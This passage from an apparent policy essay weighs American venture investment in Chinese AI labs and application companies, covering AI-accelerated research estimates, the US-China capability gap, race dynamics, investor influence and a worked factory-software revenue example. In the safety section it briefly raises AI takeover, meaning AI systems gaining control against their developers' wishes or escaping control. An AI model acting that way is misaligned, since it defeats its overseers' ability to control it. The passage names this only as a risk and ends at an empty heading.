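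*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists reasons for caution. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other labs. METR attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance, but calls that figure tentative. It is more confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

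Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speedup of the researchers themselves. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Progress comes from both compute and better software. If compute grows no faster than before, software must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
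2. Better software takes both researchers' labor and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labor has to speed up by the square of that, or about four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speedup must keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra's rough guess for today is ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speedup at about 12 times. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

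The word "naive" matters because a pace that has doubled once is consistent both with the early stage of an explosion and with a large boost to research from AI that later levels off. METR's result also comes from a period when Anthropic's compute was growing, so it does not show whether r is above one when compute is fixed. I think the result does rule out the idea that automated AI research is too speculative for an investor to consider, especially since a venture fund that starts today will probably still own its companies in 2036.

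### How far behind the Chinese labs are

The argument applies only to Chinese labs that are close enough to the frontier to matter. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 convinced many people that some are. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), earlier estimates put China six to 12 months behind, and in April the US government's testing center judged DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, estimated that Kimi K3 had cut the gap to between three and five months.

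The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI" by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. That claim was probably too strong even in July. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, presumably chosen to be favorable, and *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counted only 12 on which Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

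By some measures, the gap between American and Chinese AI has almost closed. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports a Bloomberg Intelligence comparison in which China's shortfall on leading benchmarks fell to 6 percent in June, from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the shortfall at about 3 percent. The Chinese state owns China Daily, but others were also finding at the time that the gap was narrowing.

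Then Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, made its main index harder. The Chinese entrepreneur 祁 (2026) describes the result in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"). In early December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, and the best models from OpenAI and Google scored 62. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and came 12th. It had come fourth on the old version of the index.

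Much of the apparent change since the summer therefore comes from the new test. But that test may be the better guide here, because Artificial Analysis added real software engineering and scientific research tasks, which are closer to what an automated AI researcher would have to do. It also added more questions that it keeps private, so a lab cannot easily train its model on them. When a test is too easy, strong models all score near the top, and a gap of 3 percent can hide a large difference in ability.

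None of these scores converts neatly into months. However, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026. The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese, but this is still only a rough guide to the gap between countries. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the gap at up to nine months. Three to nine months is a fair summary of the recent estimates.

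All of these comparisons use publicly available models, but the feedback loop runs on the models a lab uses internally. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the acceleration at Anthropic is much clearer once its unreleased models are included. If American labs are holding back more than Chinese ones, the gap between their internal models is wider than the published one. 祁 suspects that American labs are pulling ahead because their AI is already helping to improve itself. That is possible, but one revised index is not much evidence for it.

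### Why a lead might matter less

**Compute and experiments.** AI researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use chips. Without spare chips for experiments, a million automated researchers would spend most of their time waiting. The largest training runs also take months, and each generation of AI may have to wait for the next to finish training.

Forethought replies that better software lets each experiment use less compute, so the same chips can run more of them. Labs can also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. As for training time, a lab whose methods become 30 times as efficient could use a factor of ten to build a larger model and the remaining factor of three to finish training sooner. Forethought concludes that the need to train new models would probably delay an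 explosion rather than prevent one, but it treats both bottlenecks as open questions.

I find the objection more convincing than the reply on whether doubling times will fall to days, but it gives less reason to stop worrying about leads. If compute limits research, the lab with more chips benefits more from automation, and American labs have more chips. A Chinese lab would then have trouble using either its automated researchers or an American investor's money.

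A lead in AI is worth less if followers can copy the leader's work. Chinese labs can read published research and use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. They do not have to repeat the leader's failed experiments, which is probably one reason they stayed months rather than years behind American labs.

Copying takes time, though. If a lab needs two months to distill a rival's new model, it falls behind by a factor of only 1.1 when capability doubles every year, but by a factor of four when capability doubles every month. The leader can also stop publishing and keep its best model to itself, so that rivals have no answers to train on. Labs have already become secretive about research that speeds up research. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

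American money does less harm in a Chinese lab if copying stays easy, because the lab would have caught up anyway. If copying becomes hard, the lab has to do more of its own research, which is what the money pays for. So this objection is most reassuring if AI progress stays slow, when there is least to worry about anyway.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the effects of AI depend on how quickly people adopt it. After a better model is invented, companies have to build products on it, and workers, managers and regulators have to change how they do things, which can take decades. Factories took a long time to benefit from electricity because their owners first had to rearrange them around it. On this view, a six-month lead in models is a minor advantage because an army or an economy will take years to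 absorb a new model.

Sebastian Mallaby makes a similar point in the Council on Foreign Relations' 2026 podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*. He thinks that when models are only three to six months apart, the speed and ingenuity with which people build applications may matter more than the gap. His guest Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in Biden's White House, agrees about short leads but says quicker application could not make up for a lead of 18 to 24 months. He also thinks the disadvantage of being six months behind will grow as models become more expensive to train.

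The example in which only the leader speeds up shows how a six-month lead could become a two-year one within half a year. For that to happen, only the lab that made the AI has to adopt it, not hospitals or factories, and the labs are adopting it very quickly. But Narayanan and Kapoor have a strong case when it comes to using a lead against another country, since a navy cannot replace its ships in six months however good its software is. Hacking may be an exception, because the victim of an attack does not have to adopt anything.

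Anyone convinced by Narayanan and Kapoor should drop the explosion argument and judge a Chinese lab mainly by its likely military use. They should also worry relatively more about companies that spread AI through an economy, though many opponents of funding frontier labs regard those companies as harmless.

### Would a wider American lead be safer?

Most people who make this argument assume, as this section has so far, that Americans are better off if an American lab reaches an intelligence explosion first. People who worry about AI safety disagree about this. Their main concern is an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control against their developers' wishes.

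Those who favor an American lead say it would leave time to make AI safe. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it for this work. A lab nine months ahead can stop for six months to fix a dangerous model and still be in front, whereas a lab two weeks ahead will be tempted to continue without fixing it. Aschenbrenner has since started a fund that invests in AI, so he has a financial stake in this view.

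*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race in which each AI team can go faster by taking fewer precautions. When the teams are close together, skimping on safety is more likely to win the race, so they skimp more. If the model is right, funding the lab in second place would make both labs more dangerous by narrowing the gap between them.

The opposing view is that pursuing a lead creates the race. Each lab hurries because it expects the others to hurry, and a government that wants to stay ahead will hesitate to slow its own labs down. You also can't tell from a lab's nationality whether it can control what it builds, and an AI that escapes control is as much of a problem if an American company built it as if a Chinese one did.

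Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, thinks an intelligence explosion at the current pace would likely "cause everyone to die". The labs he discusses stopping are American. Some people inside the labs are worried too. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

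The American lead over China, even if it widened, would give Anthropic, OpenAI and Google time to be careful only if they agreed to use it together or the government made them, because they are one another's closest competitors. In December, the three were within three points of one another on Artificial Analysis's scores, and the best Chinese model was 15 points behind the lower two. If Anthropic stopped for six months, OpenAI or Google would probably pass it long before Moonshot did.

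Supporters of an American lead can reply that Congress can regulate three American companies but not a Chinese one, and that rules will be easier to pass if nobody can say China is about to catch up. This seems right to me, and it means the value of a lead depends on whether Americans would use it to slow down. Aschenbrenner's argument gives no reason to want a lead that the labs will use to go faster.

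### Investing in a Chinese lab and in an American one

The dispute makes little difference to whether an American should fund a Chinese frontier lab. Both those who want a wide American lead and those who fear the race will refuse, the first because the money would narrow the lead and the second because it would intensify the race by giving American labs another reason to hurry.

A few people might disagree with both. If China and the United States were about equal, each could gain from the other's restraint, and they might be more willing to sign a treaty. Mallaby suggests the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a possible model for an AI safety agreement. But equal rivals also have the most reason to cut corners on safety until they sign, and venture capital seems a reckless way to create a balance of power.

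The two views disagree about funding American labs. On the first view, an investor who turns down Moonshot should be glad to fund Anthropic or OpenAI instead, at least if the lab would use some of its lead for safety. An investor could ask what would make the lab delay a model, and whether anyone outside the company can check. On the second view, moving $20 million from Moonshot to Anthropic leaves about as much money funding work that could lead to an explosion, and may bring one sooner, because Anthropic is closer to one and has better access to chips. An investor who holds this view should fund neither, or back companies that do not train frontier models.

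The same $20 million pays for even less time at an American lab with a bigger budget, so one fund's choice matters less there. But American investors as a group supply so much of these labs' money that their collective choices matter far more.

Congress could ban investment in Chinese frontier labs with the support of both sides. But people who fear the race would think the ban addressed the smaller part of the problem. They want limits on how fast OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can develop AI, and a rule about investing abroad cannot set those limits.

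## The case for investing in Chinese AI companies

People who defend American investment in China see the country as a large, inventive economy that will develop AI with or without American money, and they ask what Americans lose by staying out. Few of them start by assuming that there will be an intelligence explosion.

Bill Gurley, one of the best-known American venture capitalists, made his career at Benchmark, which invested in Manus, so he is defending his old firm's decision as well as a principle. Gary Rieschel, an American, and Duane Kuang founded Qiming Venture Partners in Shanghai in 2006. Rieschel told the Hoover Institution (2025) that Qiming managed about $12 billion, including a fund for the Chinese government, and was raising its ninth dollar fund. Both founders therefore stand to gain if American institutions return. The industry's lobby, the National Venture Capital Association,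 is more cautious and has mostly asked the Treasury for clear definitions and less paperwork, not for the freedom to fund anything.

### Returns for American savers

The simplest reason to invest is that some Chinese AI companies will make a lot of money, and most of a fund's profit goes to limited partners such as pension funds and universities.

Interconnected's *Benchmark Invests in Manus* argues that a venture investor can treat political trouble as just another way for a company to go to zero, because most start-ups in an early-stage fund can fail as long as one returns 100 times the money. Interconnected guesses that Benchmark put about $60 million of its $425 million fund into Manus at a valuation of $500 million. Cognition, which makes a coding agent, was then valued at $4 billion. Cognition had much more revenue, but Interconnected suspects that Manus's nationality also lowered its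 valuation.

A discount like that can offset a lot of risk. Suppose a start-up would be worth $1 billion if it were American, and an investor can buy in at a valuation of $500 million. If the company's prospects are otherwise the same, the discount offsets a 50 percent chance that the American or Chinese government wipes out the investment.

Rieschel thinks investments throughout China are now cheap. He estimates that about as much venture capital is available there as 20 years ago, though the market is far larger and more sophisticated, so investors face little competition for deals. Qiming's early record was good. Its investment in Tigermed, a clinical research firm, returned Qiming's entire first fund, and a diabetes drug company later returned a billion dollars.

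These are a manager's stories about his best deals. Better evidence would be how much cash dollar funds in China have paid out to limited partners, after fees, compared with American funds of the same age. Rieschel himself says foreign money in China is stuck because the Chinese authorities more or less closed the market for new listings for 18 to 24 months. He describes an investor with 32 percent of its assets in venture capital, when its plan allowed 23 percent for venture capital, private equity and hedge funds combined. He suspects that some endowments blame geopolitics for leaving China because they don't want to admit how badly they misjudged this.

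Kuang told The Information that a run of recent listings should bring Americans back. But even after a company lists, an investor paid in renminbi still has to get the money past China's capital controls, as Bohan Lou, a Shanghai-born partner at the American venture firm Chemistry, points out in Manifold's 2026 podcast *Venture Capital and Technology in China with Bohan Lou*. Lou thinks ByteDance would be a trillion-dollar company if it were American, yet its shareholders have had great difficulty selling.

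Gurley raised a deeper problem in an interview with the podcaster Tim Ferriss (2025). He suspects that the Chinese government may not care whether its companies become very valuable, since it pushes them to produce cheaply and dislikes entrepreneurs who grow too prominent. Lou visited a drone fair in Shenzhen where every niche seemed to have 200 competitors, and he doubted that many of them made money. Such fierce competition is much better for people who buy drones than for people who own drone companies, so the conditions that Gurley admires may also explain why investors in these companies do badly.

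The financial gain to the country as a whole would be small. At the pace of early 2025, Americans were putting less than $560 million a year of venture capital into Chinese technology companies. If a year's investments earned ten percentage points more than the American alternative, the gain would be less than $56 million a year, or about 17 cents per American. At the 2018 peak, it would have been about $5 per American. The higher return is a good reason for a fund manager to invest, but the national gain is too small to matter much in Congress against even a modest security risk.

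### What an investor learns

Gurley worries most that Americans will make bad policy because they misunderstand China. He thinks many of them hear the word "communism" and picture a state-run economy that cannot innovate. On a ten-day trip in 2025, he saw provinces competing with one another and hundreds of companies competing to make solar panels, electric cars and robots. He gives the example of lidar, the laser sensors that cars use to detect their surroundings. He says a Chinese solid-state version costs about $130 per car, compared with $5,000 for the one on a Waymo, the American driverless taxi.

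Lou adds that the ignorance is mostly on the American side. Chinese founders follow American technology closely, and when he published an article about Chinese venture capital, he knew that people in China would translate it. If China knows much more about America than America knows about China, America has something to gain from investors with inside access to Chinese companies.

The knowledge benefits the country only if it reaches people outside the fund, which sometimes happens. Rieschel sits on working groups about technology policy, and he asks US officials whether they think a central planner told Alibaba to gut the state's banks by building Alipay, its payment service. He says that 97 percent of payments went through the banks before Alipay and its main rival appeared, and that ten years later 93 percent of online purchases bypassed them.

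But much of this knowledge is available to anyone who visits China. Gurley toured Xiaomi's car factory because he had known its founder since 2005, when the founder ran a different company. The head of Ford had taken the same tour about six months earlier and had one of the cars shipped to Michigan, without Ford having to invest in a rival. The companies that the US government would most like to understand may also be the hardest to visit. Gurley heard on his trip that DeepSeek and Unitree were not meeting Westerners.

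A shareholder sees accounts, customer lists and product plans that a visitor cannot. The venture firms' internal memos are good evidence of this, but they became public only because of a congressional investigation. An investor usually promises to keep a company's secrets, and a director has legal duties to the company, so neither would be a good source of intelligence.

Requiring investors to notify the government of their deals is a more dependable way to learn what they know, and a ban gives up that information. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (October 2026) reports that the firm's analysts had expected the Treasury to begin by requiring notice of biotech deals, so that officials could learn where the risks were. Instead, the proposed rule would prohibit many of those deals outright. The need for information is a fairly good reason to require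 notification when a company's danger is uncertain, but it is not a reason to fund a company whose danger is already clear.

### Influence over a company

Defenders of investment also hope that American shareholders will improve a company's behavior. An investor might persuade it to move abroad, turn down police contracts or test its models for dangerous abilities. A contract or board record would be convincing evidence if it showed that the company made a change at an investor's request and gave something up to do so.

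The closest to a documented case comes from medicine. When Qiming invested in Tigermed in about 2007, 95 percent of the company's trials were for generic drugs. Rieschel, who joined the board, says that within five years 95 percent were for new drugs, because Tigermed had become the first Chinese company to run trials to an international standard. This probably did patients some good. But Rieschel is the only source for the story, and better trials were also good for business. He is himself skeptical of investors who claim credit for such changes: "No, you didn't do that, the CEO did that."

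In AI, Manus is the best candidate for a case where an American investor influenced a Chinese company. Semafor reported in May 2025 that its staff were spread across the United States, Singapore, Japan and China, and that it kept all its data outside China on servers run by Western companies. It moved its headquarters to Singapore at around the time Benchmark invested. An American investor would probably ask for these arrangements, but a company that wanted American customers and American AI models would also make them on its own. No public document shows that Benchmark made them a condition of investing. Beijing later showed that it still had power over the company despite these arrangements.

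GGV and Walden treated police business as a reason to invest, which is evidence against the idea that American investors steer Chinese AI companies away from such customers. There is also no documented case of an American investor persuading a Chinese AI company to test a model more carefully or delay its release.

This isn't surprising, because an investor usually owns little of the company. Benchmark's $60 million bought 12 percent of Manus if the $500 million valuation included the new money, or 10.4 percent if it didn't and the company was worth $575 million after the round. Either way, other people owned nearly 90 percent. Preferred shares normally give the fund a veto over a few large decisions, such as selling the company, but not over which customers the company serves, and the fund's limited partners don't have that veto.

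An investor has the most power before it invests. Its contract could forbid sales to the military and police, require outside safety tests, and make the company buy back the investor's shares if it breaks the terms. Lou says China is friendlier to investors and harsher on founders than Silicon Valley, so the founders of an ordinary start-up might agree to these terms. But a start-up with several offers would probably choose an investor who asked for less. A promise not to help the army also offers very little protection if the army insists and the dispute goes to a Chinese court.

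The argument that American investors can influence Chinese AI companies is most believable when a company badly wants something only Americans can provide and Beijing doesn't consider its business strategic. Frontier labs fail the second condition and, increasingly, the first. A fund that relies on this argument should be able to name the change it wants and the clause in the investment agreement that would secure it.

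### Founders who move towards America

In May 2025, senators asked Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, whether Benchmark's investment in Manus was in the national interest. He said that America's greatest advantage in digital technology had been bringing in the world's best people and giving them access to venture capital. Microsoft benefits from this, because it hires many of those people and rents computers to the companies they found, but his argument clearly has some merit. Lou, for example, came to Yale from Shanghai, worked at American AI start-ups and now invests in them.

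Defenders of investing in Chinese AI companies extend the idea to founders who are still in China. An American investor introduces the founder to American customers and engineers, and the founder gradually builds more of the company around them. If the founder eventually moves, the United States gains a company that China loses.

Smith made a narrower argument, for bringing people to the United States and funding them there, and he avoided endorsing the Manus deal. Supporting the stronger claim would require comparing Chinese founders who took American money with similar founders who did not, and seeing how many in each group left China. Even that comparison could mislead, since founders who already hope to leave are more likely to seek American money.

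Manus moved to Singapore rather than the United States, and evidence on migration suggests that universities and employers do more than venture funds to bring Chinese AI researchers to America. MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked AI researchers, found that 38 percent of the top researchers at American institutions in 2022 came from China, about the same share as grew up in the United States. Most Chinese researchers arrive as students or employees, and a visa officer can do more to keep them than a venture fund can.

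People also move back to China. Rieschel attributes the rise of Chinese biotechnology to foreign drug companies that opened laboratories in China and sent thousands of well-trained scientists home to work in them. About five years later, many of those scientists left to start Chinese companies. He considers this a success, and for medicine it may be one, but someone worried about AI would take it as a warning that contact with foreign companies can build up a competitor.

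The argument is much stronger for founders who have already moved to the United States. Lou believes that some American firms have had internal policies against backing companies owned mostly by Chinese citizens, even when the founders had moved there. Refusing to invest may be prudent in individual cases, but as a general policy it seems foolish, because it pushes talented people towards Chinese investors after the United States has attracted them.

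### Restrictions and self-reliance

In April 2025 the US government restricted sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier rules. Gurley wrote that the decision would "enhance & accelerate Chinese AI innovation", the opposite of its purpose. Rieschel makes a similar argument about technology in general. He says the chip industry has four or five choke points, where a few companies control something everyone needs, and that this has misled Washington into thinking every industry works that way. He thinks AI and biotechnology are too spread out for anyone to choke off.

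There is some evidence that restrictions lead China to find substitutes. In 2024, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and elsewhere studied American companies whose Chinese customers had come under export controls. The suppliers lost a total of about $130 billion in market value and did not find new customers to make up for it. The economists also pointed to signs that China had responded by innovating more at home and buying more from other countries.

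Semafor's Reed Albergotti accepts that scarcity has made Chinese researchers more inventive. But he objects that China was already trying to end its dependence on American chips, so Washington can't have caused all of that effort, and that some of the new methods relied on distilling American models. He thinks the controls probably did slow China down, by an unknown amount. To show that they backfired, Gurley would need evidence that China is further ahead than it would have been with the chips, not just a list of Chinese inventions since 2022.

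Most of this is about chips and does not transfer easily to money. When the United States stops selling a chip, Chinese AI companies have to buy from Huawei or another local supplier, which gains customers, revenue and practice. A Chinese company that loses an American investor looks for another one, which doesn't require anyone to develop new technology.

If the Chinese state replaces American investors, a company's ownership changes in a way that Americans may dislike. A city government that funds a start-up wants local factories and national self-sufficiency, whereas a start-up with only private foreign shareholders has at least someone in the boardroom who wants it to sell abroad and stay out of politics. This seems to be the best version of the self-reliance argument for venture capital, but it assumes that foreign shareholders have some influence, and the evidence for that is not very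 clear.

Rieschel's own account of Chinese industrial policy further weakens the case for investing. He says that the government spent decades supporting petrol cars that nobody abroad would buy, and that its chip funds lost huge sums to corruption. If state investors are that bad at picking companies, an American who wants to slow Chinese AI should want them to replace American investors. But he also notes that the government does much better when it creates demand and lets private companies compete, as it did in 2025 by ordering every state-owned enterprise to adopt AI. The outcome probably depends on which approach the government takes.

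Gurley later warned of a different danger. In a February 2026 conversation transcribed by StationLM, he called Chinese open-source models the biggest threat to American dominance in AI. He warned that heavy regulation at home might leave "a fence around the US" while China supplied everyone else. That is a reason to let American labs compete freely but hardly a reason to fund Chinese ones, and an investor who agrees with him about the threat should find it harder to justify buying shares in Moonshot.

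### If other countries' investors take the deals

All of these arguments are stronger if other foreign investors would replace American ones. Suppose a Chinese robotics company wants $20 million and an American ban stops a Californian fund from investing. If a fund in Abu Dhabi invests at the same price a week later, the company still delivers its robots on schedule. The Abu Dhabi fund gets the profit and the board seat, and the US government no longer hears about the deal.

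Kuang says investors from Europe, the Middle East and other parts of Asia are already investing in Chinese AI companies. He has an obvious reason to tell Americans they are missing out, but there are real examples. In 2024 the Financial Times reported that Prosperity7, a fund owned by Saudi Arabia's state oil company, had joined a funding round of about $400 million for Zhipu.

America's allies appear to have studied investment abroad much more than they have banned it. In January 2025 the European Commission recommended that EU governments review their companies' foreign investments in chips, AI and quantum technology, including deals made since 2021, to collect information. Romania Insider's *The European Union strengthens FDI screening* describes a new EU investment law, in force since July 16, 2026. That law covers foreigners who invest in Europe, so it doesn't apply to a German fund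 that invests in Shenzhen. Britain can review some overseas deals under its National Security and Investment Act of 2021, although Parliament wrote that law mainly for takeovers at home. Taiwan is stricter and has long required its companies to get approval before they invest in mainland China.

Rhodium Group explains that the Treasury itself is worried about the gap. Under the proposed rule, American drug companies would lose access to Chinese discoveries that European companies could still buy. The rule would also apply to Americans at foreign firms. An American executive at a European company would personally have to notify the Treasury of certain deals he or she knowingly directs. A European fund might respond by keeping Americans away from its China business, or by not hiring them. Rhodium expects Washington to press its trading partners to adopt similar restrictions, using the economic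 security clauses in its recent trade deals.

Until they do, a unilateral ban does Americans some harm and may achieve less than it appears to. How much less depends on whether other investors' money is as useful as American money. Defenders of investment cannot argue both that American money is irreplaceable and that others will replace it. Kuang says American capital has "the highest propensity to invest in breakthrough technology". If so, other investors are not a full replacement, and an American ban would slow some Chinese companies down. If American investors are no more useful than others, the ban does little harm to China, but then it is hard to see why a Chinese company would change its behavior or open its books to please an American investor.

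A famous lab that many investors want to fund may be able to replace American money easily, while an obscure start-up that needs an introduction in California may not. If so, the ban would have the least effect on the famous labs, which are the companies that worry Washington most.

### Would shared business interests make war less likely?

Gurley told Ferriss that bad policy towards China could, "God forbid", end in a third world war, and that he would rather engage with the Chinese government and negotiate. This draws on the old idea that countries that make money from each other have a reason not to fight.

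The most famous argument that business ties discourage war is Norman Angell's *The Great Illusion* (1910), which held that trade and finance had made conquest pointless even for the winner. Four years later Britain and Germany, which traded heavily with each other, went to war. Angell had called war futile, not impossible, but 1914 is still an awkward example for anyone who expects business to keep the peace.

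Later scholars used statistics to test whether trade reduces conflict. *The Kantian Peace* (1999), by John Oneal and Bruce Russett, compared pairs of countries between 1885 and 1992 and found that those with more trade relative to the size of their economies had fewer military disputes. Katherine Barbieri's *The Liberal Illusion* (2002) found that pairs very dependent on trade with each other had more disputes. The results differ partly because Barbieri measured how much of a country's trade went to one partner, while Oneal and Russett measured trade as a share of the economy. The results are hard to interpret with any measure, because countries that trade a lot also tend to be neighbors, and neighbors have more to quarrel about.

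Investment might work differently from trade. Erik Gartzke, Quan Li and Charles Boehmer argued in *Investing in the Peace* (2001) that open capital markets let governments show they are serious without using force. A leader who makes threats scares investors away. Because losing investment costs the country money, the other side has reason to believe the threats and may make a deal before anyone fights.

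Investment can deter a war only if the amount is large enough for its loss to hurt. At the pace of early 2025, the United States and China trade as much in goods in about two and a half hours as American venture capitalists invest in Chinese technology in three months. If trade on this scale doesn't deter a war over Taiwan, a few more stakes in software companies won't either. The loss would also fall mainly on the American shareholders, who have no say in what Beijing does, while the Chinese company would already have spent the money.

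Dale Copeland's *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) offers a better argument for allowing investment. Copeland thinks a country that depends on trade will keep the peace if its leaders expect trade to continue, but may fight if they think others are about to stop trading with it. The standard example is Japan in 1941, facing an American oil embargo. On this theory the money invested hardly matters, but a ban could do harm by leading China's leaders to expect further cutoffs in trade, especially if the ban covered every AI company and added to restrictions on chips, remote computing and biotechnology.

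Beijing is also building its own controls on outbound investment and technology, and Rhodium describes the truce between the two governments as already shaky. Copeland's theory gives Congress a reason to keep a ban narrow and to say credibly where it will stop, because a Chinese leader who expects the ban to keep growing has less to lose from a confrontation. The theory does not imply that Americans should fund companies that supply the Chinese army.

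## The case for funding applications such as AI-enabled manufacturing

A compromise between the two camps is to fund Chinese companies that apply AI but not those that build frontier models. Moonshot and DeepSeek sell roughly what Anthropic and OpenAI sell, so they often take customers from American labs. A company that sells inspection software to factories doesn't compete with the labs and may even be their customer.

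Two goods are complements if more use of one raises demand for the other, as with printers and ink, and substitutes if it lowers that demand, as with butter and margarine. Supporters of the compromise think Chinese frontier models are substitutes for American ones and Chinese applications are mostly complements. They usually have AI-enabled manufacturing in mind, which covers robots, cameras that spot faulty parts, and software that designs products or plans production. They add that Americans buy a lot of what Chinese factories make.

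Supporters can also point out that China wants factory AI for reasons that have little to do with beating OpenAI. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, says in The New York Times' *China's Not the Problem. We Are* (2026) that China's workforce peaked more than a decade ago and that young people don't want factory jobs. Robots are one way to keep the factories running. He thinks Beijing cares more about putting AI to everyday use than about superintelligence. But whatever Beijing's reasons are, whether an application company helps American labs depends on which models it buys.

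### A factory-software company

Suppose a company in Suzhou sells repair software to factories. When a machine stops, the software sends the sensor readings and camera images to an American lab's model, which returns a likely cause and instructions for the repair crew. The company pays the lab 10 cents for each of these tasks. It has 200 customers, and each factory runs 500 tasks a day for 300 days a year. That makes 30 million tasks, so the lab earns $3 million a year. (All of these numbers are illustrative.)

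An American fund now invests $20 million, and the company expands to 600 factories. The lab earns another $6 million a year from the 400 new ones. A quarter of them would otherwise have bought similar software from a German competitor that uses the same lab's models at the same price. The lab would have earned $1.5 million of that anyway, so the expansion adds $4.5 million a year to its revenue.

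The same investment would instead cost the American lab money if the company switched to a Chinese open-weight model, at 2 cents a task, before expanding. The company would have a strong reason to switch, because its annual bill for models with 600 factories would be $1.8 million instead of $9 million. The American lab would earn nothing from the new factories and would lose the $1.5 million that the German competitor would have paid it.

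The general rule is:

change in the lab's revenue = new work × (*s* − *d* × *r*)

Here "new work" means the cost of the added tasks at the American lab's price, which is $6 million in the example. The company spends a share *s* of that sum on American models. A share *d* of the new work comes from competitors, which had been spending a share *r* on American models. The investment helps American labs if *s* is greater than *d* × *r*, which is 25 percent in the example. If the German competitor had already switched to a Chinese model too, *r* would be zero, and the investment could not hurt the labs' sales.

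Who receives the 2 cents also matters. If the company runs the open-weight model on its own computers, it spends the money on chips and electricity, and the Chinese lab gains only another user who reports faults and builds tools. If the company buys access directly from the Chinese lab, the lab gets up to $1.8 million a year that it can spend on training its next model. An investor who refused to fund Moonshot could then fund it indirectly through a company that buys its services.

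### Which models a Chinese company can buy

The company in Suzhou would have trouble buying an American model. OpenAI does not offer its products in mainland China, as Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) notes. Anthropic doesn't either, and in September 2025 it extended its ban to companies more than half owned by Chinese companies, wherever they operate.

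Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) cites the Chinese state's power over companies as one reason for the restrictions. Anthropic also worried that Chinese companies would use Claude to improve their own models through distillation and to compete with American and allied technology companies. The worry about competition applies to application companies as much as to labs.

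An Anthropic executive put the cost of the company's ban on sales to Chinese firms in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars" of revenue, according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). At $3 million each, that is the business of at least 33 companies like the one in Suzhou. An investor who funds Chinese applications to help American labs would be funding customers that Anthropic has already turned away.

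OpenAI and Google are less strict. In July 2026 both confirmed that they supply AI to the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026). The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as having ties to the Chinese military. The sales are legal because US export controls apply to particular companies and places, and Singapore isn't one of those places (The News International, *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms*, 2026).

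The Suzhou company could therefore open a subsidiary in Singapore and buy a model there for its customers in Vietnam or Mexico, but the lab's terms may still forbid it to use the model in a factory in Suzhou. *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) describes reports that Ant Group and ByteDance got around such terms by reaching Claude through overseas entities and cloud services, after which Anthropic stepped up its efforts to detect them. A start-up that relies on such a workaround could suddenly lose its main supplier, so investors should ask about it before investing.

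Pressure also comes from the Chinese side. Chan says that China requires developers to register AI models in advance. The rules mainly cover services for the public, so they may not apply to a repair tool used inside a factory. Even then, a large company may not want to depend on an American supplier. Alibaba banned its employees from using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from July 10, 2026, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026).

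The same article cites a Reuters report that China's commerce ministry was discussing limits on foreign access to the best Chinese models. Such limits might push application companies outside China back towards American models, but anyone could keep using the models that Chinese labs have already published.

The complement argument is strongest for companies that have left China, such as Manus, which ran on American models. Jing Yang, The Information's Asia bureau chief, says in Analyse Asia's *The Real Reason Chinese AI Startups Are Going Global with Jing Yang* that founders of consumer software must now choose between China and the rest of the world at the start, because censorship and data rules prevent one product from serving both.

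Factory software probably faces fewer censorship problems, since censors are unlikely to object to a report on a broken pump. The Suzhou company might use a Chinese model in China and an American one abroad. If a third of its new work were abroad, the American lab would gain $0.5 million a year from the expansion, one-ninth of what it would gain if the company used the lab's model everywhere.

### What companies choose when they can choose freely

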